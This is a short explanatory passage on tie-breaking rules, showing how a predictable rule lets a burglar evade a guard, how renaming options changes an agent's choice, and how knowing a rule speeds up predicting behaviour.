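A known tie-breaking rule also helps opponents. Suppose a guard can watch one of two identical doors, A or B, and breaks ties alphabetically, so he always watches A. A burglar who knows this will use door B and succeed every time, whereas a guard who tosses a coin stops half the attempts. The doors are equally good to guard only while the burglar can't predict the guard's choice.

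Tie-breaking rules that depend on names can also change an agent's behavior when only a name has changed. If your friend breaks ties alphabetically, they take the motorway rather than the river road. If the satnav starts calling the motorway a "trunk road", they take the river road, although both journeys are as long as before. A predictor therefore has to know the names the agent uses as well as the rule.

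A secret rule makes an agent consistent, but it doesn't help someone predicting the agent for the first time. If your friend has privately decided to take the river road whenever the times are equal, you may need to watch several drives to be confident of the habit. Even if your friend were tossing a coin, you would see five river-road trips in a row about 3% of the time. Being told the rule is much quicker. Once you know that the walker goes east whenever both directions are equally good, you can predict the walker's choice at all 100 tied corners.
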